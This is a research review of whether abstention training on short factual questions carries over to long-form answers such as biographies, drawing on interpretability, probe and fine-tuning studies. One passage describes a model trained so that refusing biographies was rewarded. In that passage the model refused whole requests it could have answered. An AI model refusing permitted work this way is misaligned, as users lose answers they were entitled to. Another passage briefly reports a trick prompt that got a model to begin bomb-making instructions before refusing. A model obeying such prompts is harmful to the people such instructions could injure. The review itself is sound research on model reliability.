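Yang and colleagues emphasise that long-form training helps on short questions. The benefit is clearest in UUR, which was 71.3% for Llama after long-form training, nearly twice the 38.6% after short-form training. But Llama also stated far fewer of its known facts correctly after long-form training, so its expression accuracy was only slightly higher, at 65.0% against 63.7%. Mistral's expression accuracy on short questions was better after short-form training, at 64.1% against 60.8%.

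The results of mixed training suggest a simpler explanation, at least for Llama. Although 70% of its mixed training data was long-form, Llama behaved on short questions almost exactly as it did after short-form training alone. Its long answers were much closer to those of the model trained only on long-form data. Perhaps a model trained on both formats learns a separate behavior for each, while a model trained on one format applies the same behavior to both. Mistral doesn't fit this explanation as well, because mixed training gave it a lower UUR on short questions than either pure method.

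Yang and colleagues also varied the share of long-form data from 10% to 90% while keeping the total amount of data constant. Over that range, Mistral's expression accuracy fell by 7.8 points on short questions. On long answers, it rose at first and then declined.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On long text, probes trained on short answers score about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long text. On short answers, the two differ by less than 0.05.

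The short-form and long-form training sets in *UNCLE* differed in more than answer length, so the difference in results can't all be attributed to length. The long-form data included biographies, one of the benchmark's domains, whereas the short-form data was general trivia. The short-form examples also taught models to refuse a whole question, while the long-form examples taught them to hedge one claim among several. A cleaner experiment would use the same facts and labels in both sets and change only the format. No published work seems to have replicated *UNCLE*'s comparison on newer models.

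*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared the TruthRL training method with a much simpler approach, in which the original model answers every question and a confidence score determines which answers to withhold. When both answered the same share of questions, TruthRL's advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones largely disappeared. Most of the remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly. If this holds generally, abstention training adds little new information about which answers are likely to be wrong. It mostly teaches the model to act on signals it already had, and the model may not learn to do so when writing paragraphs.

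### KnowRL and FAITH on a common benchmark

Besides auditing VeriScore, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods and gave every version the same tests. The short-form tests were 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The long-form tests were the biographies and general factual requests. Unlike *UNCLE*, the benchmark gave the models the question without any instruction to express uncertainty.

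Two of the five methods, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short answers and give credit for abstention. KnowRL's correctness reward gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining earns a higher expected reward than answering when the model's chance of answering correctly is below two thirds. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to each question, adds that estimate to the prompt, and rewards the model for responding accordingly.

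| | SimpleQA questions declined | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.2% | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 |
| KnowRL | 82.2% | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 |
| FAITH | 0.0% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 |

KnowRL's short-form abstention rose by only one point on SimpleQA and by less than two on TruthfulQA, so there was almost no gain to transfer to its biographies, which grew longer and less precise. The abstention reward cannot explain the drop in precision, because precision had already fallen to 0.270 after the initial stage of supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning started.

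A stronger test would start with a KnowRL model that does abstain, such as the one KnowRL's developers released. When Amatya and colleagues tested that model on 500 SimpleQA questions, it declined 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. It also answered only two correctly, down from nine. The common benchmark instead uses a retrained version based on Llama.

FAITH made the model's long answers as brief as its short ones. Its supervised stage uses short reference answers as targets, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to three. Reinforcement learning didn't restore the length. The model never declined a SimpleQA question, and its slightly higher precision comes from biographies that contain less than one claim on average. These results show that a habit learned on short answers can completely take over long ones, but they don't show whether abstention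 carries over.

The untrained model may be the most informative of the three. It declined four fifths of the SimpleQA questions without any prompting, but it wrote biographies with more than 27 claims, fewer than half of which were supported according to VeriScore. After the rough correction for VeriScore's errors, about two fifths would still be unsupported. The comparison is loose because SimpleQA covers different and deliberately difficult facts, but abstaining often on short questions evidently doesn't prevent a model from making many unsupported claims in a biography.

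### Refusing to write the biography

One study, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does claim that caution learned from short-form data generalises to long-form tasks. The evidence comes from two small models trained on short and long answers together. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FActScore biography requests and MiMo-7B about 20%.

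The training rewards suggest another explanation. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so the model should guess unless its chance of being right was below 10%. On long ones, the main part of the reward was 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. The grader's instructions exempt disclaimers from needing evidence, so a refusal would earn the 1. It could then lose up to 0.2 for containing too little information, leaving about 0.8. A detailed answer was therefore worth attempting only if it had at least an 80% chance of containing no errors.

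The long-form reward therefore favoured refusal far more strongly than the short-form one did. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version trained only on short questions, so the refusals could have come entirely from the long-form training. The model also refused to answer at all, rather than deciding which particular claims to make.

With the training set-up used for the final experiments, Qwen3-4B also made fewer claims per biography, 8.0 on average instead of 16.6, and the share that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. It therefore made slightly more correct claims than before, about 6.1 per biography instead of 4.8, and far fewer wrong ones. This is a good result for the combined training, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from transfer.

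In a smaller, more discouraging experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, even though the format hadn't changed. Abstention learned through other training methods may depend less on the prompt's wording, but reports of transfer tests should state whether the long-form prompts ask for uncertainty. *UNCLE*'s prompts do, so its results may overstate how often the same models would hedge in response to an ordinary request.

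### When "long-form" means one sentence

Some research on "long-form" answers uses text much shorter than a paragraph. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) report good results for "short and long-form generations", but their long-form prompt asks for "a single complete sentence". They leave paragraphs and biographies to future work.

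Their method decides which questions a model should decline without needing the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all ten answers give Elling the same nationality, the entropy is 0. If they give ten different birth years, it is 2.30. If four answers about the prize agree and the other six all differ, it is 1.75. Questions with entropy above a chosen threshold get "I don't know the answer" as their training target, and the others keep the model's usual answer. With a threshold of 1, the model would learn to decline the questions about both the prize and the year, while with a threshold of 2 it would learn to decline only the one about the year.

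Tjandra and colleagues score each model by its distance from an ideal model that answers everything correctly, so lower is better. On questions from the same datasets as the training data, the distance fell from 0.380 to 0.364 for sentences and from 0.467 to 0.428 for short answers. Both improvements are modest, and in both cases the model was trained and tested in the same format.

The paper shows that even a small change of format can make the training labels unreliable. R-Tuning-U, an older method, also measures how much a model's answers vary, but it compares their exact wording, so it counts "Paris is France's capital" and "The capital of France is Paris" as disagreement. It improved the distance for short answers, from 0.467 to 0.438, but for sentences it made the distance considerably worse than with no training, raising it from 0.380 to 0.521. Two paragraphs about the same person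 will differ in wording far more than two sentences, and they will also include different facts, so grouping whole answers by meaning would no longer show which claim the model is unsure of.

### Figures for commercial models

Developers also publish results for much larger models than those in the experiments above. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, for a slightly lower net score. If short-form abstention and long-form accuracy moved together, Mythos 5.1 should also make more false claims than Mythos 5 in long answers, but this comparison concerns factual questions, not the claims in a biography.

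When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published long-form error rates for seven of its models. On biography requests, these ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% with web browsing disabled. With browsing enabled, the range was 1.0% to 5.7% for five of the models. OpenAI's charts don't include abstention rates. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures describe different models, so they can't show whether the two behaviours are correlated.

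Even for a single model, a low long-form error rate could come from web search or from knowing more facts, even if the model abstains no more often than before. A model can know a lot and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on *AA-Omniscience* for factual recall but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one. A model like this might write very accurate biographies of well-known people and still invent a year of birth for Marta Elling.

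## Why the same fact can be recalled in one format and missed in another

Labels from short questions apply to a biography only if the model can recall roughly the same facts while writing one. Even then, it has to act on its uncertainty without being asked about each fact.

### Five facts, asked separately and together

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested whether models recall the same facts in both formats. They chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half popular and half obscure, and had a language model write five short questions about each. A long request then combined the five. The one on the Punic Wars, for example, asks for a discussion covering when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with.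 Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered in both formats, and a grader model marked each fact right or wrong.

Nearly every model was either right in both formats or wrong in both for 73% to 78% of the facts. The other facts were right in only one format, usually the short answer. Much of the agreement came from facts that were wrong in both. The share right in both minus the share wrong in both ranged from −0.01 to −0.51 across models. At 75% agreement, a difference of −0.01 means 37% of facts were right in both formats and 38% were wrong in both. A difference of −0.51 means 12% were right in both and 63% were wrong in both. So of the facts these models got right at least once, roughly 40% to 70% were right in only one format.

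Length may not be the only reason. Each short question was worded only one way, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed if the question had been rephrased. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the form of a name, such as "NYT" for *The New York Times*, turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right in every type of model it tested. The grader also marked a fact wrong if the long answer left it out.

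In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. ul Islam and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of handling several requests builds up, but the first questions may also have been easier. Most of the models got only 30% to 50% of the short questions right, so 51.3% for the first fact is surprisingly high if long answers only make recall harder.

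Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The next answer was correct 57% of the time after four correct answers and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. One error can lead to another, but a run of correct answers is also a sign of a topic the model learned well, and this dataset mixes very popular topics with very obscure ones.

### What overlapping circuits can show

To look for an internal explanation, ul Islam and colleagues examined 240 facts in four small Qwen models. The models answered half of the facts correctly in both formats and the other half in only one. The researchers switched off parts of each model one at a time and measured how much the score of each fragment of the answer fell. They then collected the most important parts into a set, called a circuit, until it recovered at least 90% of the original score.

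The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. It averaged 0.316 for facts answered correctly in both formats and 0.272 for the others. If each circuit had 50 parts, they would share 24 in the first case and about 21 in the second. Six similarity measures together predicted which group a fact belonged to with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

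Switching off a part of the model can show that it contributes to a particular answer, but the comparison between formats is only a correlation. When a fact is right in only one format, the model has usually written a different name or date in the other, and different words may require different parts of the model, whatever caused the mistake. How well the model knows the fact could also affect both overlap and accuracy. Even the facts that were right in both formats had an overlap below one third, so recall evidently doesn't require very similar circuits. A causal test would copy internal activity from a successful answer into a failing one and check whether the right fact appeared.

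### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using short prompts instead of paragraphs. Most of their experiments used a very small model, Pythia-410M, with made-up countries and capitals, which let them control exactly what the model had seen.

In the first stage of training, one copy of the model learned 1,000 facts as statements such as "The capital of A is B". Another copy learned the same facts in five forms, including questions and instructions. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new facts, all as statements. The table shows how often each copy then produced the new capitals. Neither copy had seen any of the prompt forms in the table during training, except the first.

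| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The statement-only copy had learned the new facts but couldn't produce them as list entries, and four times as much training in the second stage didn't help. The other copy had learned from different facts how to respond to list prompts. This ability carried over even when the first stage taught currencies instead of capitals, and partly carried over when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital. Performance improved much less on the prompts in the last two rows, which had no two adjacent fragments in common with the first-stage forms.

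Jang and colleagues then replaced the model's internal state just before the answer. Copying the state from the statement prompt into the list prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Using a state from a prompt about another country raised it to 95.1%. Copying the state from the list prompt into the statement prompt reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. For these models and prompts, the state just before the answer controls whether the model produces a fact it has learned.

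If abstention works in a similar way, a model trained to hedge in biographies of some people could also hedge in biographies of others. Training it to decline short questions might help much less, because the words just before a claim are so different, as in "Elling was born in" and "When was Marta Elling born?" But Jang and colleagues tested neither abstention nor paragraphs. Larger models have also been trained on most facts in many forms. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is somewhat bigger than Pythia-410M, scored 60.3% on the list prompt after statement-only training.

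In much larger models, wording seems to matter less than the surrounding text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant overall effect of rephrasing, although rephrasing could still have changed whether a model recalled a particular fact. Each model was also given a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, and the strongest models could supply 95% to 98% of the facts this way. The same models failed on 25% to 33% when they answered stand-alone questions without reasoning first.

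That gap is partly due to a stricter standard for the stand-alone questions. A model passed the passage test if it succeeded on either of two tasks, but it had to answer all four stand-alone questions correctly, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 still missed 17% of the facts it could supply from a passage. A short-question test might label such facts unknown, and training would then teach the model to withhold facts it could have written correctly.

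ul Islam and colleagues more often found the opposite, with models missing facts in long answers that they had got right in short ones. The difference may come from the text around the fact. Calderon and colleagues supplied accurate prose by human writers, while the models in the other study had to write their own and cover five requests at once. A biography is closer to the second case, so it would be risky to assume that it helps recall.

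### When the option to abstain is itself the cue

A model could also recall the same facts in both formats but abstain only when something in the prompt triggers it. Ling, Liu and colleagues studied one such trigger in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, since updated with newer models). They gave three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, all with definite answers. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Offering a random word such as "Triangular" instead of "Unknown" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points.

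When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models solved 66% of the problems on which they had abstained. Guessing alone would give 50%, so the result is consistent with the models being able to solve about a third of these problems and guessing on the rest. Their abstention still carried some information, since they chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the problems that had no definite answer.

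These tests measure logical reasoning, where "Unknown" can mean that the premises don't settle the matter, which is different from failing to recall a date. On multiple-choice questions, most of which tested knowledge of subjects such as science and medicine, the extra option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The large effect therefore may not apply to factual recall in models that haven't been specially trained to abstain.

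However, such training can make the presence of an "unknown" option a strong cue to abstain. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) trained a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on data in which the correct response to 1% to 7% of the examples was the letter of an "unknown" option. He then added "Cannot be determined" as an option to science questions that all had answers. The trained versions chose it for 63% to 95% of the questions, compared with 14% for the original model. Without that option, they scored 68% to 77%, close to the original's 76%, so they had kept their knowledge.

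Using several formats for the refusal examples prevented this habit, which suggests that the model had learned the single format along with the refusal. Rath didn't test these versions on free text, so it is unknown whether their abstention would disappear there. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, abstention disappeared when they removed the instruction to say "I don't know".

An ordinary request for a biography contains neither a list of options nor such an instruction. The model also writes from left to right. Once it has written "Elling was born in", a year or a place is almost the only natural continuation, so it usually has to start hedging or skip the statement before it reaches the missing fact.

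### Two possible failures and a way to separate them

Short-form abstention training can therefore fail in a paragraph in two ways. With a **shifted boundary**, the model can recall different facts in the two formats, so it learns to abstain on the wrong ones. With an **untriggered behaviour**, it lacks the same facts in both formats but doesn't abstain in the paragraph because the cue is missing. Labels taken from long answers would help with a shifted boundary but would do little for an untriggered behaviour, which needs examples of abstaining inside paragraphs.

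The *UNCLE* results for Llama point more towards an untriggered behaviour, because most of the unknown facts that it failed to hedge in paragraphs came out wrong or missing. A more direct experiment would measure recall in both formats before the model has any abstention training:

1. **Measure recall.** For each of several thousand facts, sample 20 answers to a short question. Then let the model write a biography, stop it just before the fact and sample 20 continuations. Count a fact as known in a format if at least 15 answers are right and as unknown if at most one is. Set the others aside. Repeat the short questions in a second wording to see how many facts change category for reasons unrelated to length.
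2. **Train on short questions.** Teach one copy of the model to abstain on questions about other people. Train a control copy on the same questions without any refusals.
3. **Request biographies.** Name the facts to include, as *UNCLE* does. Use an ordinary request first, then one that requires "sure" or "unsure" after each fact.

The two explanations predict different results for the copy trained to abstain:

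| Recall before training | If the boundary has shifted | If the behaviour is untriggered |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown in both formats | Hedged or omitted under either request | Stated wrongly, but marked "unsure" when the request provides a place for it |
| Known only in short answers | Stated wrongly and marked "sure" | Too few facts to explain the errors |
| Known only in paragraphs | Hedged or omitted unnecessarily | Too few facts to explain the lost answers |

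The first row matters most, because a shifted boundary can't explain why a model asserts facts it doesn't know in either format. The model should also mark facts it knows in both formats as "sure". Otherwise, the new request may only have made it express doubt about everything. Both failures could occur together, and comparing the number of facts in each row would show how much each contributes.

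Recall needs to be measured a second time after training, because fine-tuning can make a model seem to have forgotten facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases the new answer had the wrong format or length, and a prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the correct answers. The control copy would show whether any such change came from the refusals or from fine-tuning in general.

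If the model still labeled as "sure" facts that it couldn't recall in either format, it might have had an internal sign of doubt and failed to use it, or it might have had no such sign while writing the paragraph. Researchers couldn't tell which from the text alone, so they would have to examine the model's activations.

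## Internal signals that an entity is known

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each fragment of text. If they differ consistently between people the model recognises and people it doesn't, the model could use that difference both to decline a question about an unfamiliar hydrologist and to limit what it states in her biography. Researchers have found such a known-entity signal in several models, and by changing it they can make a model refuse to answer or invent an answer. But almost all of these experiments used short prompts, and a model can recognise a person without having learned the fact it is about to state.

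### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

At each point in a text, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated concepts. A concept tends to correspond to a direction, a pattern across the whole list that can be present more or less strongly.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths, a₁, a₂ and so on, and sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by multiplying each strength by its direction d and adding up the results:

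x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty for every non-zero strength. The penalty forces the network to describe each activation with only a few directions, and these often match concepts that a person can name. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, use an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model with 131,072 directions, about 37 times as many as there are numbers in the activation. Only about 30 are active at a time.

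Nobody labels the directions during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

### Separating known names from unknown ones

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

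They then ran the autoencoders on the activation at the last fragment of each name. They scored each direction by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. A direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked directions by their lowest score across the four types, to avoid directions that worked only for films or only for cities.

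The directions that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers and worked for all four entity types. One known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

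A difference in activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

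These additions were about twice as large as the activations, so they show the direction's effect at far above its normal strength. The researchers also altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on this direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

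The autoencoders learned their directions from the base model, before any chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal, and short-form abstention training might do the same.

The signal also affects recall. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and some carry a person's attributes from the name to where the answer will appear. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. So when the model represents a name as unknown, it may be less able to retrieve the information it has stored about that person.

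Steering also works on a much newer model, Gemma-4-12B. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) added a single familiarity direction at one layer. Adding it with one sign raised refusals for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and adding it with the opposite sign lowered refusals for unknown entities from 73% to zero. The prompts were Polish questions that asked for a one-sentence answer.

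### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a pathway that leads the model to decline, saying it has too little information, is active for any question. If the question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities suppress this pathway and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate these features strongly enough, so the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

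The same mechanism explains one kind of hallucination. According to Anthropic, the known-entity features can suppress the default when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. For example, when asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper in his field that he hadn't written, but it declined when asked the same about a less familiar researcher. Suppressing the known-entity features eventually made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

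This account of the mechanism is incomplete. The interventions had to be strong, and boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Anthropic also notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

It is also unclear whether the default still operates in the middle of a biography. The pathway is active partly because the prompt is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed that format and gave the model only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". A request for a biography normally comes in a conversation, but the researchers traced the pathway at the start of a reply, where the model can easily decline.

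Another example in Anthropic's account suggests why abstaining may be harder later in a response. After a trick prompt led Claude to start giving bomb-making instructions, features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused only at the start of the next one. That refusal concerned safety rather than a missing fact, but if the same pressure applies to facts, it would push a model to complete a statement it has begun, even if its activations mark the name as unfamiliar.

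### Recognising a person and knowing a fact

The known-entity signal is a reason to expect some transfer. Marta Elling's name appears in both a short question about her and a request for her biography, so it should produce a similar signal in both. If short-form training makes an unfamiliar name more likely to trigger "I don't know", the biography request might trigger it too.

The most likely result would be a refusal to answer at all, because the signal is about the person and not about any particular claim. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports something similar from collecting long answers about court cases. Models often refused to write about less famous cases, so the team used landmark ones.

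The signal is too coarse for a person the model partly knows, because it only distinguishes familiar people from unfamiliar ones. Elling would count as known under Ferrando and colleagues' rule because the model knows her nationality and employer, so the signal would make the model more likely to state her year of birth too.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognizing an entity and knowing about it. The study asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters to identify famous, obscure and made-up people and places in one sentence. In every model, a probe distinguished famous names from made-up ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But when each model answered five times about each of 42 famous athletes, the smallest was correct all five times for none of them and the largest for 19. The strict grading counted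 some answers as wrong because they had been cut off. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6 and 33.

As in biographies, the small models often identified the athlete correctly but added a false achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Recognising a name as unfamiliar also had almost no effect on these models' answers. Across 2,520 answers, including those about obscure and made-up athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. A model may therefore fail to abstain even when a probe can easily read the signal that a name is unfamiliar.

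Ferrando and colleagues found a separate direction that predicts whether a particular answer will be wrong. It is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Measured just before the answer, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That is well above chance, but much weaker than the signal that separates famous names from made-up ones in the Polish models.

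### Detecting made-up details in long text

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* uses probes to score each fragment of generated text by how likely it is to belong to a made-up name, date, citation or other specific detail.

To create training data, the researchers had models write long answers to prompts from LongFact and from a collection ten times larger, which included biographies, research topics and court cases. They also told the models to include as many specific details as possible, so the answers contained many errors. Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the details, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers trained the probes to treat the last two groups as hallucinations.

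As with VeriScore, a true detail that is too obscure to verify counts against the model, so a probe may partly learn to recognise obscurity. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling method caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The simplest version is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and leaves the model unchanged. A stronger version also trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probability to its own words. For long answers, the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten rewrites of each detail.

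| Method | General long answers | Medical long answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes were not trained on any medical dialogues from this test set, so their scores there are good evidence that they work on unfamiliar requests. Even the best probe misses many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details, it catches about 70% of the hallucinated ones. In a text with 80 supported details and 20 hallucinated ones, it would flag about 14 of the hallucinated ones and 8 of the supported ones.

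A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the error could be detected before the model made it, because the probe reads the activation of a fragment that the model has already written. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits, and the probe can detect it after those digits are written, when it is too late to leave the date out.

A probe attached to one model can also detect errors in text that another model wrote, if the first model reads that text. Its AUROC is typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text, so the signal isn't purely about the writer's own knowledge. The probe may be responding largely to how plausible a detail looks to a knowledgeable reader.

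Models have much more trouble reporting these errors in words. When asked whether individual sentences from their own answers contained a hallucination, they had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia answers, but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning them to answer this question helped only slightly. The activations evidently contain information about errors in long text that the models can't easily report, which fits the idea that models fail to use their uncertainty when writing paragraphs.

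### Moving a probe between short and long answers

Because short answers are much cheaper to label, the researchers trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on short answers alone. More data helped, but at every training size these probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long text than probes trained on long text, the same asymmetry as in *UNCLE*.

A gap of 0.10 is large in this setting. The main linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.85 on long text, so a probe scoring 0.10 lower would do no better than perplexity, which scored 0.76 and needs no training. The short-form probes pick up some signal that carries over to long text, but perhaps not enough to justify training them for this purpose.

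The two sets of training data differed in more than length. The model had answered each short question either correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. Long answers contain many details that the model gets right only some of the time, and a probe trained on the short questions would have had no such examples. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the paragraph format.

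### Acting on the signal

A probe can make a model abstain without training it to do so. In one experiment, researchers used a probe to monitor answers to SimpleQA questions and replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any fragment scored above 0.5. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76 out of every 100 questions and got about 21 right and 55 wrong. With it, the model attempted 19 and got about 10 right and 9 wrong. The monitor removed most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones, and the researchers concluded that this loss makes the method impractical for now.

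The experiment involved only short questions, and the same rule would work badly on a biography. Suppose a biography contains 20 details, all correct, and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the false alarms are independent, there is an 88% chance of at least one, which would be enough for the rule to stop the biography. A useful version would have to remove or hedge only the flagged details.

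Training the adapters sometimes made the models more cautious, although the training data contained no examples of abstention. An adapted Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a sports match, then added that it couldn't confirm this. In a two-paragraph treatment plan, the original model recommended specific drug doses, one of them too low, while the adapted model named the drugs without giving doses. For abstention training to carry over to longer text, it would have to produce hedges like the first example and omissions like the second.

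But these are a few selected examples, and the researchers call the effect anecdotal. They saw it only when the probe was attached to the last layer and the training did little to preserve the model's usual behaviour. A similar, lightly constrained adapter on Llama-3.1-8B won only 34% of comparisons with the original model in a test of general answer quality. When the researchers strengthened the constraint, the figure rose to 53% and the probe worked almost as well. They didn't measure how often either version hedged, so the extra caution may have been part of a general decline in quality.

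### When an error looks like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) challenge this use of internal signals most directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about a subject, not whether the answer is true. For example, a model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city, and its activations could look much like those for recalling a correct fact.

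To test this, they had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentence openings, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the attention from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model was relying heavily on the name. They called other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of the unfamiliar Brenda Johnston.

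They also used monthly Wikipedia page views to divide the subjects into low, middle and high popularity groups. The table shows LLaMA's results for the low and high groups and for all three combined.

| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| All three groups | 29% | 11% | 60% |

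Associated hallucinations made up only about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects, but 29% of those on the most popular. They were also much harder to detect than unassociated ones. A probe on the last position in LLaMA distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated ones with only 0.69. The probability of the answer, a common measure of confidence, scored 0.86 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.49 for associated ones.

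The same problem limited abstention training. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and keep answering 1,000 it had got right. On new examples, it refused 82% of the prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, where a familiar association had misled it. That was no higher than the 29.5% refusal rate on prompts it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate on prompts that had led to them only to 33%.

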